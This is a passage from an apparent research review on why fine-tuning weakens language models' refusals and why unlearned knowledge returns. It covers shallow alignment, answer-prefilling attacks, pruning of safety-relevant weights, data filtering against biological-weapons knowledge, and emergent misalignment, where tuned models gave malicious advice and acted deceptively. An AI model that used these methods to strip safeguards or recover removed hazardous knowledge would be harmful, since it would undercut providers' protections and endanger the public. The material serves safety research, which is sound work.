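−t g + ½ t² H g

The part of the weight change that grows in proportion to training time t may avoid the directions that matter for refusals, while the part that grows with t² moves the weights into them. The damage grows with the square of the movement in those directions, so it would grow with t⁴. Doubling a short training run would then multiply the damage by 16, and a model could seem stable for a while before its refusals failed quickly.

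Springer and colleagues proved this for models that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the second term leads towards the sensitive directions. They didn't measure that term in a real model because doing so would take too much computation, so the theory offers a possible cause that hasn't been confirmed. They instead measured how far the finished update extended into the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this measurement mostly separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones. When they used LoRA, they found no clear relationship between the measurement and the damage.

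### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Refusals usually start with one of a few phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper, a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, argues that refusal training mostly changes these first few tokens and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. It calls this shallow safety alignment.

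In one test, a version of Llama 2 with no refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate dropped to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't go on to help. The opening words also affected the chat model, which had received refusal training. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 51.5% of cases.

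Harmless examples may weaken refusals by changing how a model begins its answers. A chat model has learned to begin ordinary answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a customer's examples often start with the answer itself. The model predicts those first tokens badly, so they produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large steps also disturb the openings of refusals. Consistent with this explanation, most of the damage came early in training. After ten steps on a file of chat summaries, Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmful-response rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%.

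To test whether the opening words were responsible, the researchers changed the loss so that training could barely alter the first five tokens of an answer. They also tried raising the learning rate slowly over the first ten steps, and tested the two measures separately and together. The table gives Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmful-response rate after each kind of training.

| Training | Chat summaries | Database queries | 100 harmful examples |
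|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
| Gradual start only | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| First tokens protected only | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Both | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

For harmful examples, protecting the first tokens made most of the difference, which is good evidence that openings matter there. For the two harmless files, the gradual start alone removed nearly all of the damage, and protecting the first tokens without it didn't reduce the damage from the chat summaries. So the experiment supports the idea that oversized early steps cause the damage, but it's weaker evidence that they do so through the opening words.

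*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests two versions of Llama 3.1 that had received extra refusal training and were then damaged by tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples each. Making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the harmful-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The researchers also copied the last layer's internal activity from the model as it was before the Alpaca tuning, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for a refusal as the first word. A high figure is to be expected here, because a model chooses its next word directly from the last layer's output, so copying that output almost guarantees the same choice.

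In a model with shallow alignment, internal activity can still distinguish harmful content from harmless after the first sentence of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The deeper into the answer the marker was placed, the more clearly the activity distinguished harmful content from harmless. Only the effect of this activity on what the model writes seems to be shallow.

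### A small part of the weights

Refusals may also be fragile because few weights support them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the weights that mattered mainly for refusals. With fewer than 3% of its weights set to zero, the 7-billion-weight model went from refusing all the harmful requests to refusing fewer than 10% of them. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

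This intervention shows that refusals depend on those weights, but not that a customer's training breaks refusals by changing them. To test the second claim, Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and tuned the rest on Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase, which is a lenient definition of harm.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
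|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing safety-relevant weights helped when the model was trained on ten examples but hardly at all with 100, even when two thirds of the weights could not change. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new ways to bypass the old safeguard. Shallow alignment would make this easy, since training only has to change the first few words of an answer, and many different weights can influence those words. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites other work in which freezing such weights also failed to keep a model safe.

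There may not even be a fixed set of safety weights to freeze. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for safety, including the one from Wei and colleagues. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured the overlap, meaning the parts selected by all ten runs as a share of those selected by any run. They couldn't reproduce one method's results. For the other three, the overlap was between 28% and 72% in most cases, but only 1% in one. The overlap fell further when they left out parts that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

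Agreement among ten runs is a demanding standard. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common, so the methods do find something real, but their results depend heavily on the requests used. Li and colleagues conclude that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods can't reliably find it.

Other researchers have looked for safety in the model's internal activity instead of its weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes work that isolated a single direction in this activity. Removing it stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work found several such directions. These interventions show that a small change can switch refusals off, but the researchers made that change directly, and a customer's training may weaken refusals in a different way.

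The 2026 paper *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one group of weights in the last layer. In a separate model that had learned to answer science questions, the same tuning made answers only 1.2 times as sensitive to the corresponding changes. This is only a correlation, but the team also tried a training method that favours weights at which small changes matter less. With 100 examples, this method lowered the harmful-response rate after tuning from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 5,000 examples, it made little difference in either model. The sensitivity therefore seems to be part of why refusals weaken when the tuning file is small, although the method doesn't target the last layer in particular.

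### Helpfulness as a habit

Every example in a typical customer's fine-tuning file ends with a helpful answer. The simplest explanation for weakened refusals is that the model learns from these examples to answer every request, including those it used to refuse.

Several observations fit this explanation. *DataShield*'s tuned models still recognised harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measured the model's leaning towards refusal or compliance at each layer. After tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance appeared earlier and ended up stronger. The new habit of complying also seems easy to correct. Ten examples of refusals brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000.

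Reddy and colleagues also looked at the mathematics and coding examples that their filter had removed. The filter took out relatively more plain arithmetic and simple programming tasks and kept more problems with elaborate reasoning. They propose that direct answers may reinforce a general pattern of immediate compliance, but describe this as only suggestive.

Qi and colleagues (2024) came closest to an experimental test when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples that trained it to be absolutely obedient. Its harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 79.5%. Those examples were designed to teach obedience, whereas a support assistant's training file only happens to contain no refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a closer case, namely when a model that learns to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused also starts to answer harmful ones.

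Habit is probably not the complete explanation. The model in the previous section that Fraser and colleagues trained on its own earlier answers lost far less of its safety behaviour, although its training file also consisted of ordinary questions with answers. If practice in answering were enough to cause the damage, the loss should have been similar. According to the formula, training on these answers changes the model little because it already gives them a high probability, which makes the gradients small.

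Harmless examples may also weaken refusals by returning a model to its earlier behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* mentions a proposal that models are "elastic", meaning that further training moves them back towards that behaviour because the original training used vastly more data than the refusal training that followed. Llama 2 answered most harmful requests before its refusal training, so a customer's file might only need to weaken the effect of that training.

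### Narrow data and the model's character

Training can also change more than a model's refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) tuned models on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. According to Reddy and colleagues, the tuned models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

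In the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Since insecure code alone did not produce the effect, it seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever wrote them. A programmer who hands over unsafe code without saying so is careless or malicious, and the model appears to take on that character more generally.

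Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate features, and found "misaligned persona" features whose strength predicted emergent misalignment. Changing the strength of these features changed the behaviour, so the evidence is causal as well as correlational. Soligo and colleagues found that models tuned on different kinds of bad data converged on a similar internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad change is more stable and reaches a lower loss than one confined to the training task, which would explain why training favours it.

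Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients show the same connection. They collected harmful answers that the tuned models gave to questions unrelated to code, then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matching secure ones. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model. Chance would give 50%, so the Qwen result is modest. Both models had already been trained on the insecure code, so the figures don't establish that the overlap existed before training and caused the change.

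Emergent misalignment probably explains little of the damage from ordinary data. Insecure code is a fault in the training file, even when the customer hasn't noticed it, and school mathematics has no comparable fault. The symptoms also differ. After training on Alpaca, an apologetic opening or a handful of refusals often restored safe behaviour, which suggests that the model's character was largely intact. But a well-meaning customer's file can easily contain errors. When Springer and colleagues tuned two small models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, the models became about as harmful as after training on openly harmful examples.

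### Whole models and add-ons

Many of the experiments behind these explanations changed all of a model's weights, but a commercial service may train only a LoRA adapter. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using different learning rates for each.

| Alpaca examples | All weights | LoRA add-on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% |
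| 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% |

After training on 100 examples with the add-on, the model was no more harmful than before, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The sudden collapse that several of these theories are meant to explain may therefore be rarer on a hosted service than in the laboratory. With 5,000 examples, the harmful-response rate rose to seven times its starting level even with the add-on, although the model kept most of its general knowledge. Under the same treatment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose much less, from 7.3% to 9.1%. None of the theories predicts which models will be less affected.

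## Why removed knowledge returns

In many experiments, unlearned facts have returned after training on files that did not contain them. If unlearning worked completely, a customer could restore a fact only by putting it in the training file.

### Two ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods generally use two collections of text. The forget set holds the material to remove, and the retain set holds ordinary text on which the model should keep performing well.

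The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, give the quantity that the software minimises, which for a text of n tokens is essentially

forget loss = (1/n) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Gradient ascent minimizes the ordinary loss without its minus sign, so each step makes the text less likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an ordinary loss of about 0.1. When gradient ascent raises that loss to 7, the token's probability falls below one in 1,000.

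The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method can go on pushing until the model breaks down. When Hu and colleagues asked one unlearned model for the titles of an invented author's books, it gave a wrong title and then repeated "Yes" and "His name" over and over. Gradient difference limits such damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

total loss = −(ordinary loss on forget set) + α × (ordinary loss on retain set)

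A larger α better protects the rest of the model's knowledge but weakens the unlearning. A third variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the probability that the model being trained gives the forget text with the probability that a reference model gives it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and works on its internal activity. Each layer of a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses as its input. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose one layer and train the model on two terms:

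forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_new(t) is the chosen layer's activity for token t in the model during unlearning, and M_old(t) is the same layer's activity in an untouched copy. The squared double bars mean squared distance. The random list u stays fixed throughout, and c scales it up. The first term pushes the activity for all forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive nothing useful. The second term keeps the activity for ordinary text where it was.

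RMU seems to work very well on the multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%. The table compares results on that test with results on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

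The method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. They had collected retain sets from the same subjects to prevent this, but general Wikipedia text worked better because training on closely related material brought back what the model was meant to forget. RMU is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

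### How a fact can survive unlearning

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a model answers a question about an author with "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. It gives the opening a probability of 0.9 and the name a probability of 0.95 once the opening is written, so the full answer has a probability of about 0.86. If unlearning cuts the opening to 0.001 and the name only to 0.9, the full answer falls to 0.0009. The model now almost never gives this answer, but the link between the author and the name is almost as strong as before, so anything that restores the opening also restores the name.

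Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They trained a Llama 2 model on TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the invented authors. The loss rose more on the standard phrasing of the answers than on the names. Even after unlearning had largely stopped the model from answering the plain question, it filled in the right name about 90% of the time when the researchers supplied the phrasing. Refusals that depend on their opening words have a similar weakness.

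According to Hu and colleagues, gradient ascent leaves such links behind because the forget loss lowers the probability of each token given the earlier ones, but does nothing specific to break the associations between different parts of a text. They tested this by training a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared. The loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony". With seven copies of the pair in the original lists, the model produced it in 8% of tests after seven training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the original lists had contained the pair only once, the model never produced it again.

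Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew which layers stored the facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning only to the second half, which lowered accuracy to 35%. The frozen layers must still have held the birthdays. Fine-tuning the model on some of the birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

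RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so most of the model stays as it was. Li, Pan and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge by training simple classifiers on the activity of every layer, and these did only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a fact may remain in the weights even if the scrambled activity contains no trace of it for a classifier to detect. Deeb and Roger later recovered most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the RMU version of Zephyr that Li, Pan and colleagues had supplied.

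One explanation for why training on other material can undo unlearning comes from a much simpler kind of model, which *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies. The model learns from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". It gives each person, place or thing its own list of numbers and scores a fact by how well the lists fit together. To forget a fact about Paris, an unlearning method changes the numbers for Paris, which also damages true facts about the city. Further training on those true facts repairs the damage by moving the numbers back, which also brings back the forgotten fact. With one method, the forgotten facts looked almost completely gone at first, but ordinary further training brought back about as much as the method had removed.

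This is only an analogy, because facts in a language model share weights in a less orderly way. But the gradient-overlap formula from the previous section applies to forgotten facts as well as harmful answers. If a customer's examples and a forgotten fact require similar changes to the weights, training on the examples makes the model more likely to produce the fact. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a mechanism of this kind for language models, but its mathematics covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, which excludes most of what a provider would want to remove.

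### Recovery and fresh teaching

The most direct way to test an unlearned model is to train it on the forget set again and measure how fast it learns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with TOFU and found that models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO regained the material rapidly, while a model retrained from scratch without it learned it more slowly. The difference suggests that the unlearned models had retained something. However, the training file contains all the answers, so any model will eventually learn them, and a method that only slows down training could pass this test without removing anything.

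Deeb and Roger test the model only on facts that are not in the training file. Comparing it with a model that never learned those facts makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose a provider unlearns the years of 500 historical events. A tester fine-tunes the model on 400 of the events, then asks it four-option questions about the other 100. The table gives invented accuracies on those 100 questions.

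| Model | Originally | After unlearning | After tuning on the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 80% | 30% | 72% |
| Original model, with no unlearning | 80% | – | 82% |
| Comparison model, never taught the facts | 25% | – | 28% |

Tuning raised the unlearned model's accuracy by 42 percentage points. The comparison model received the same training and gained only three, perhaps from practice with the question format or from lucky guesses. The difference of 39 points has to come from information that was still in the unlearned model's weights. Fazel and colleagues use this subtraction as their measure of failed unlearning:

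leakage = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the comparison model

If the comparison model had instead risen from 25% to 65%, the leakage would be only two points. That would mean the 400 facts made the other 100 easy to work out, and the test would provide little evidence about unlearning.

Deeb and Roger summarise their results with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same tuning

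In the example, the recovery rate is 72 ÷ 82, or 88%. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, so even the comparison model would score 28 ÷ 82, or 34%. The unlearned model recovered 44 of a possible 54 points above the comparison model's score, or 81%. A recovery rate of 88% therefore means most of the knowledge survived, but not exactly 88% of it, while a rate near 34% could mean none did.

When researchers invent the facts, they can easily make the comparison model by leaving those facts out of its training. For facts that a model learned in pretraining, they would have to repeat the pretraining without them. Researchers usually can't afford that, so they choose facts that seem unrelated to each other and assume that they are.

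### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger ran their test on three collections of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a version of the WMDP questions without near-duplicates. For each collection, they tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. To remove the facts, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5% on the material it was supposed to keep.

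The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three collections. The limit on collateral damage doesn't explain this. When the researchers applied RMU to the historical years so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, tuning still brought back most of the years, so the stronger unlearning had not removed the facts.

A fourth collection paired random names with random years of birth. The model could not have known these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning. After RMU, the recovery rate was again high, but after the other two methods it was below 35%, roughly the 25% expected from guessing. The original Llama 3, which had never seen the birth years, reached at most 31.2% after the same tuning, so knowing some of them helped little in guessing the rest. The 31.2% is the best result from a range of settings, which probably explains why it is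 slightly above 25%.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. If so, tests with invented facts make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. These tests are also sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an early version of the birthday test, a few names appeared twice with different years, and the unlearned birthdays came back. After the researchers removed the duplicates, most of the birthdays no longer came back.

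There are two more reasons to be cautious about the 88%. First, the questions were multiple-choice, and recognising the right answer is easier than producing it. Hu and colleagues found that further training readily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten material. Second, the test covers separate facts, and Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to adapt to a skill such as programming, because any useful training example teaches some of the skill itself.

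Information may still be in the model even when the recovery rate is low. If a removal method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others.

### The return of Harry Potter

Hu and colleagues tested whether loosely related public information could bring back an exact text. They trained a Llama 2 chat model on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until the model had memorised it, then made the model unlearn it. Next, they fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written and which they checked contained none of the excerpt. They then gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the book.

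The model reproduced much of the text before unlearning but not afterwards. After tuning on the character facts, its continuations were again much closer to the original, especially when the researchers had used gradient ascent or NPO for the unlearning. Some passages came back word for word. The character facts can't have taught the model the novel's wording, so the wording must have survived in the weights. As with the birthdays, however, the researchers had put the excerpt there by fine-tuning.

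In a second experiment, a small model, Phi-1.5, learned the TOFU authors and then unlearned ten of them. The researchers tuned it on material about one book by each author and asked for the titles of the author's other books. This experiment had a proper comparison model, another copy of Phi-1.5 that received the same tuning but had never learned about the authors.

| Tuning steps | Never taught the authors | Taught, then unlearned |
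|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 40% |
| 48 | 0% | 30% |
| 60 | 0% | 20% |

With only ten authors, each one accounts for ten percentage points. Even so, invented titles such as *Le Petit Sultan* are almost impossible to guess, and the untaught model never produced one.

More fine-tuning made the results worse. When asked for a second book by the author of *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model gave the correct title after 30 steps of fine-tuning. After 48, it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a made-up title based on the only one in its training file. A tester who checked only the final model would have missed the recovery. Longer unlearning also made titles harder to recover. With light unlearning, the success rate was above 70%.

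### Sentence form and topic

Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more than a shared topic in bringing knowledge back. A shared topic had seemed to be the cause because the character facts and the excerpt were about the same people. The researchers compared two tuning files for a Llama 2 model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. They tested the model by asking for each author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth.

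The first file contained other questions about the same ten authors as the test, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The second file contained questions about the full names of different authors, with almost the same wording as the test.

The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1, so identical sentences score 1. The average similarity to the test questions and answers was 0.23 for the file on the same topic and 0.45 for the file with the same form. The table gives the share of names the model recovered in one set of runs.

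| Tuning steps | Same topic | Same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The file on the same topic had no effect, even though its questions mentioned the authors' names. The researchers also gave both files to a model that had learned only the other 190 authors. That model recovered no names at any point, so the answers could not have come from either file. Two other scoring methods, one of them a judge model, led to the same conclusion.

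Gradient measurements fit the result. For all three unlearning methods the team tested, the gradients of the tuning file with the same form were much closer to those of the forgotten answers. This also fits the team's finding that unlearning mainly suppresses the standard phrasing. Fine-tuning on "The full name of the author is" restores that phrasing, and the name follows. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on the phrasing and the names. With enough unlearning, the same tuning file no longer brought the names back.

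Some earlier evidence that topic matters came from BLUR, a benchmark that sorts tuning files into high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten material. Its developers trained on each file for a fixed number of passes, so larger files got more gradient steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every file the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of relevant files disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. They point out that the three files were also about equally similar in form to the forgotten text, with scores between 0.18 and 0.19. That is consistent with their theory, but the comparison can't establish that form was the cause because the files hardly differed in form.

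Another test used knowledge that Llama 2 had acquired in pretraining. After applying unlearning to Harry Potter trivia, the researchers asked the model ten questions, such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?", and GPT-4o graded the answers. Training on descriptions of the characters had little effect, even though the text contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Training on similar questions about other stories, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised the scores to their level before unlearning, or higher. The higher scores suggest that some of the improvement came from practice in answering short questions, so this experiment is less conclusive than the one with invented authors.

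Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names also gives some support to the argument about form. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every test, while Japanese text with the same ending did so in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish.

Form can't be the whole explanation, though. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain sentences, with several phrasings of each, and then tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The tuning file looked quite different from the forget set, and the varied phrasing should have made the unlearning more robust, yet most of the accuracy on pretrained facts returned. Yoon and colleagues showed that varied wording helps, but mainly on invented authors, whom the model had learned about only from a small, repetitive training file. Most real facts appear in many forms in a model's training data, so unlearning one form, or even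 several, may leave others intact.

Tuning on the same kind of fact may matter as much as tuning on the same kind of sentence. Deeb and Roger drew their tuning files from the same collections as their tests, and their explanation is that tuning undoes the model's general tendency to hide those facts. None of these experiments distinguishes that explanation from the one about sentence form.

### Hosted models

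Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger, and providers rarely say whether they have removed knowledge from the models they offer for fine-tuning. An outside researcher who sees knowledge appear after fine-tuning therefore can't tell whether the provider had removed it or only trained the model not to share it.

The strongest evidence from hosted models concerns suppressed text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's own services, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 through another service. They trained the models to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full prose, then tested them on summaries of books by 32 other authors. They measured the share of each book's words that a model reproduced in sequences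 of at least five words, over 100 attempts at each excerpt.

Before tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After tuning on Murakami, the average across all models and books was 48.5%. About three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine. Such short runs are weak evidence of memory by themselves, but the researchers estimated that chance would produce results well below these. Long runs are much harder to explain without memory, and the tuned GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, in runs of more than 50 words.

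Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, had about the same effect as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories had very little effect even though the task was the same, so learning to expand summaries was not enough on its own. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text from pretraining restores a model's access to what it has stored.

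They also compared results for the books across published versions of one model. Llama-3.1-405B scored 92.0% after pretraining and between 10.5% and 24.5% after assistant training. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised the score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Recovery is clearly possible in very large models, including hosted ones, but nobody had tried to unlearn these books. The result shows how much a model can retain after training makes it less likely to quote, but doesn't measure how well unlearning would have withstood fine-tuning.

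A provider that did use unlearning could expect somewhat better protection. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse or to say they didn't know stopped giving the authors' names sooner than models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. But the models trained to refuse or say they didn't know recovered nearly all the names within a few fine-tuning steps, whereas the unlearned models recovered fewer.

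Hosted services often train only a LoRA add-on. In some of the experiments described earlier, this weakened refusals much less than full training did, but it doesn't seem to offer the same protection against relearning. Yoon and colleagues found that training a LoRA add-on restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights, although they used a learning rate 50 times higher for the add-on, which may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues also used LoRA to bring back the invented book titles.

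The risk is harder to estimate when a customer has no interest in the forgotten material, because most of the tuning files in these experiments had something in common with the forget set, and a support assistant's file may have very little. But the meaningless filler also had an effect, as did the general Wikipedia text that O'Brien and colleagues used on their models with suppressed biology knowledge, so a provider can't assume that unlearning will survive just because a customer's file is about something else. Yoon and colleagues add that a provider could reject files on a sensitive topic but would struggle to recognise harmless files that resemble the forgotten text only in form.

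A hosted service has two advantages over a model that anyone can download. It can check the answers, as Google's service did when it returned empty responses to some of the book prompts and named the book it had recognised. It can also choose when to apply unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a provider could do this after the customer's training, just before the model goes into use. The customer's data then couldn't undo the unlearning, but the provider would have to repeat the work for every tuned model and check that it hadn't damaged what the customer paid for. If the customer started another training job from that model, the provider would have to repeat the unlearning afterwards.

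## Removing a capability so that fine-tuning does not bring it back

Repeating the unlearning after every customer's fine-tuning job would be expensive, so a provider would rather prepare the base model once, in a way that no customer's training data can undo. Researchers have tried filtering the pretraining data, training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, confining the dangerous knowledge to weights that the provider then deletes, and training the model to resist further training.

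A model that withstands a long fine-tuning job may still contain the knowledge and be slow to relearn it, or it may have nothing left to recover, so the customer has to teach it the subject. As in the tests of unlearning, a comparison model that never learned the subject helps to tell these cases apart, but here the test compares how much training each model needs.

### Filtering the pretraining data

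O'Brien and colleagues trained their *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were richer in science and instructions. They filtered the data using a list of 6,178 technical terms typical of papers on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. For the first 500 billion tokens, they dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion, one version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

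In a test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Because the models' general test scores barely fell, the researchers think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. On the harder WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter had removed. The scores rose but stayed clearly below the unfiltered model's. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small part of the same training. The researchers list ten earlier tests of such safeguards, all much shorter. The longest ran for 3,000 steps, and seven ran for 1,000 or fewer.

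O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance rather than robustness, because they expect that enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model the subject. The ten-thousand-step run was small, taking about 17 hours on two processors, compared with more than 15,000 processor-hours to train the model. The researchers think suitable data would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP texts and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. How much of that went to the training texts alone is unclear.

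To measure how well a filtered model can use facts supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Without the abstract, a filtered model did little better than guessing, but with it the model nearly matched the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely fixed this weakness, but no combination of safeguards held up when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text, as a customer of a hosted service can do. They also suggest that a provider could make use of the weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted customers only.

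Teaching the model false facts worked less well than leaving facts out. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology papers to be false, then added these versions to the last stage of training. They found no convincing gain over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess answers in the tests.

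In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the documents that a classifier had flagged for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly.

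A classifier can be accurate in tests and still filter training data poorly. The most accurate classifier in Anthropic's tests was a large model with written instructions, which was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When the researchers used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than an unfiltered one. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a model, and suspect that real web pages are too different. They didn't fine-tune the filtered models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a customer could restore the lost third.

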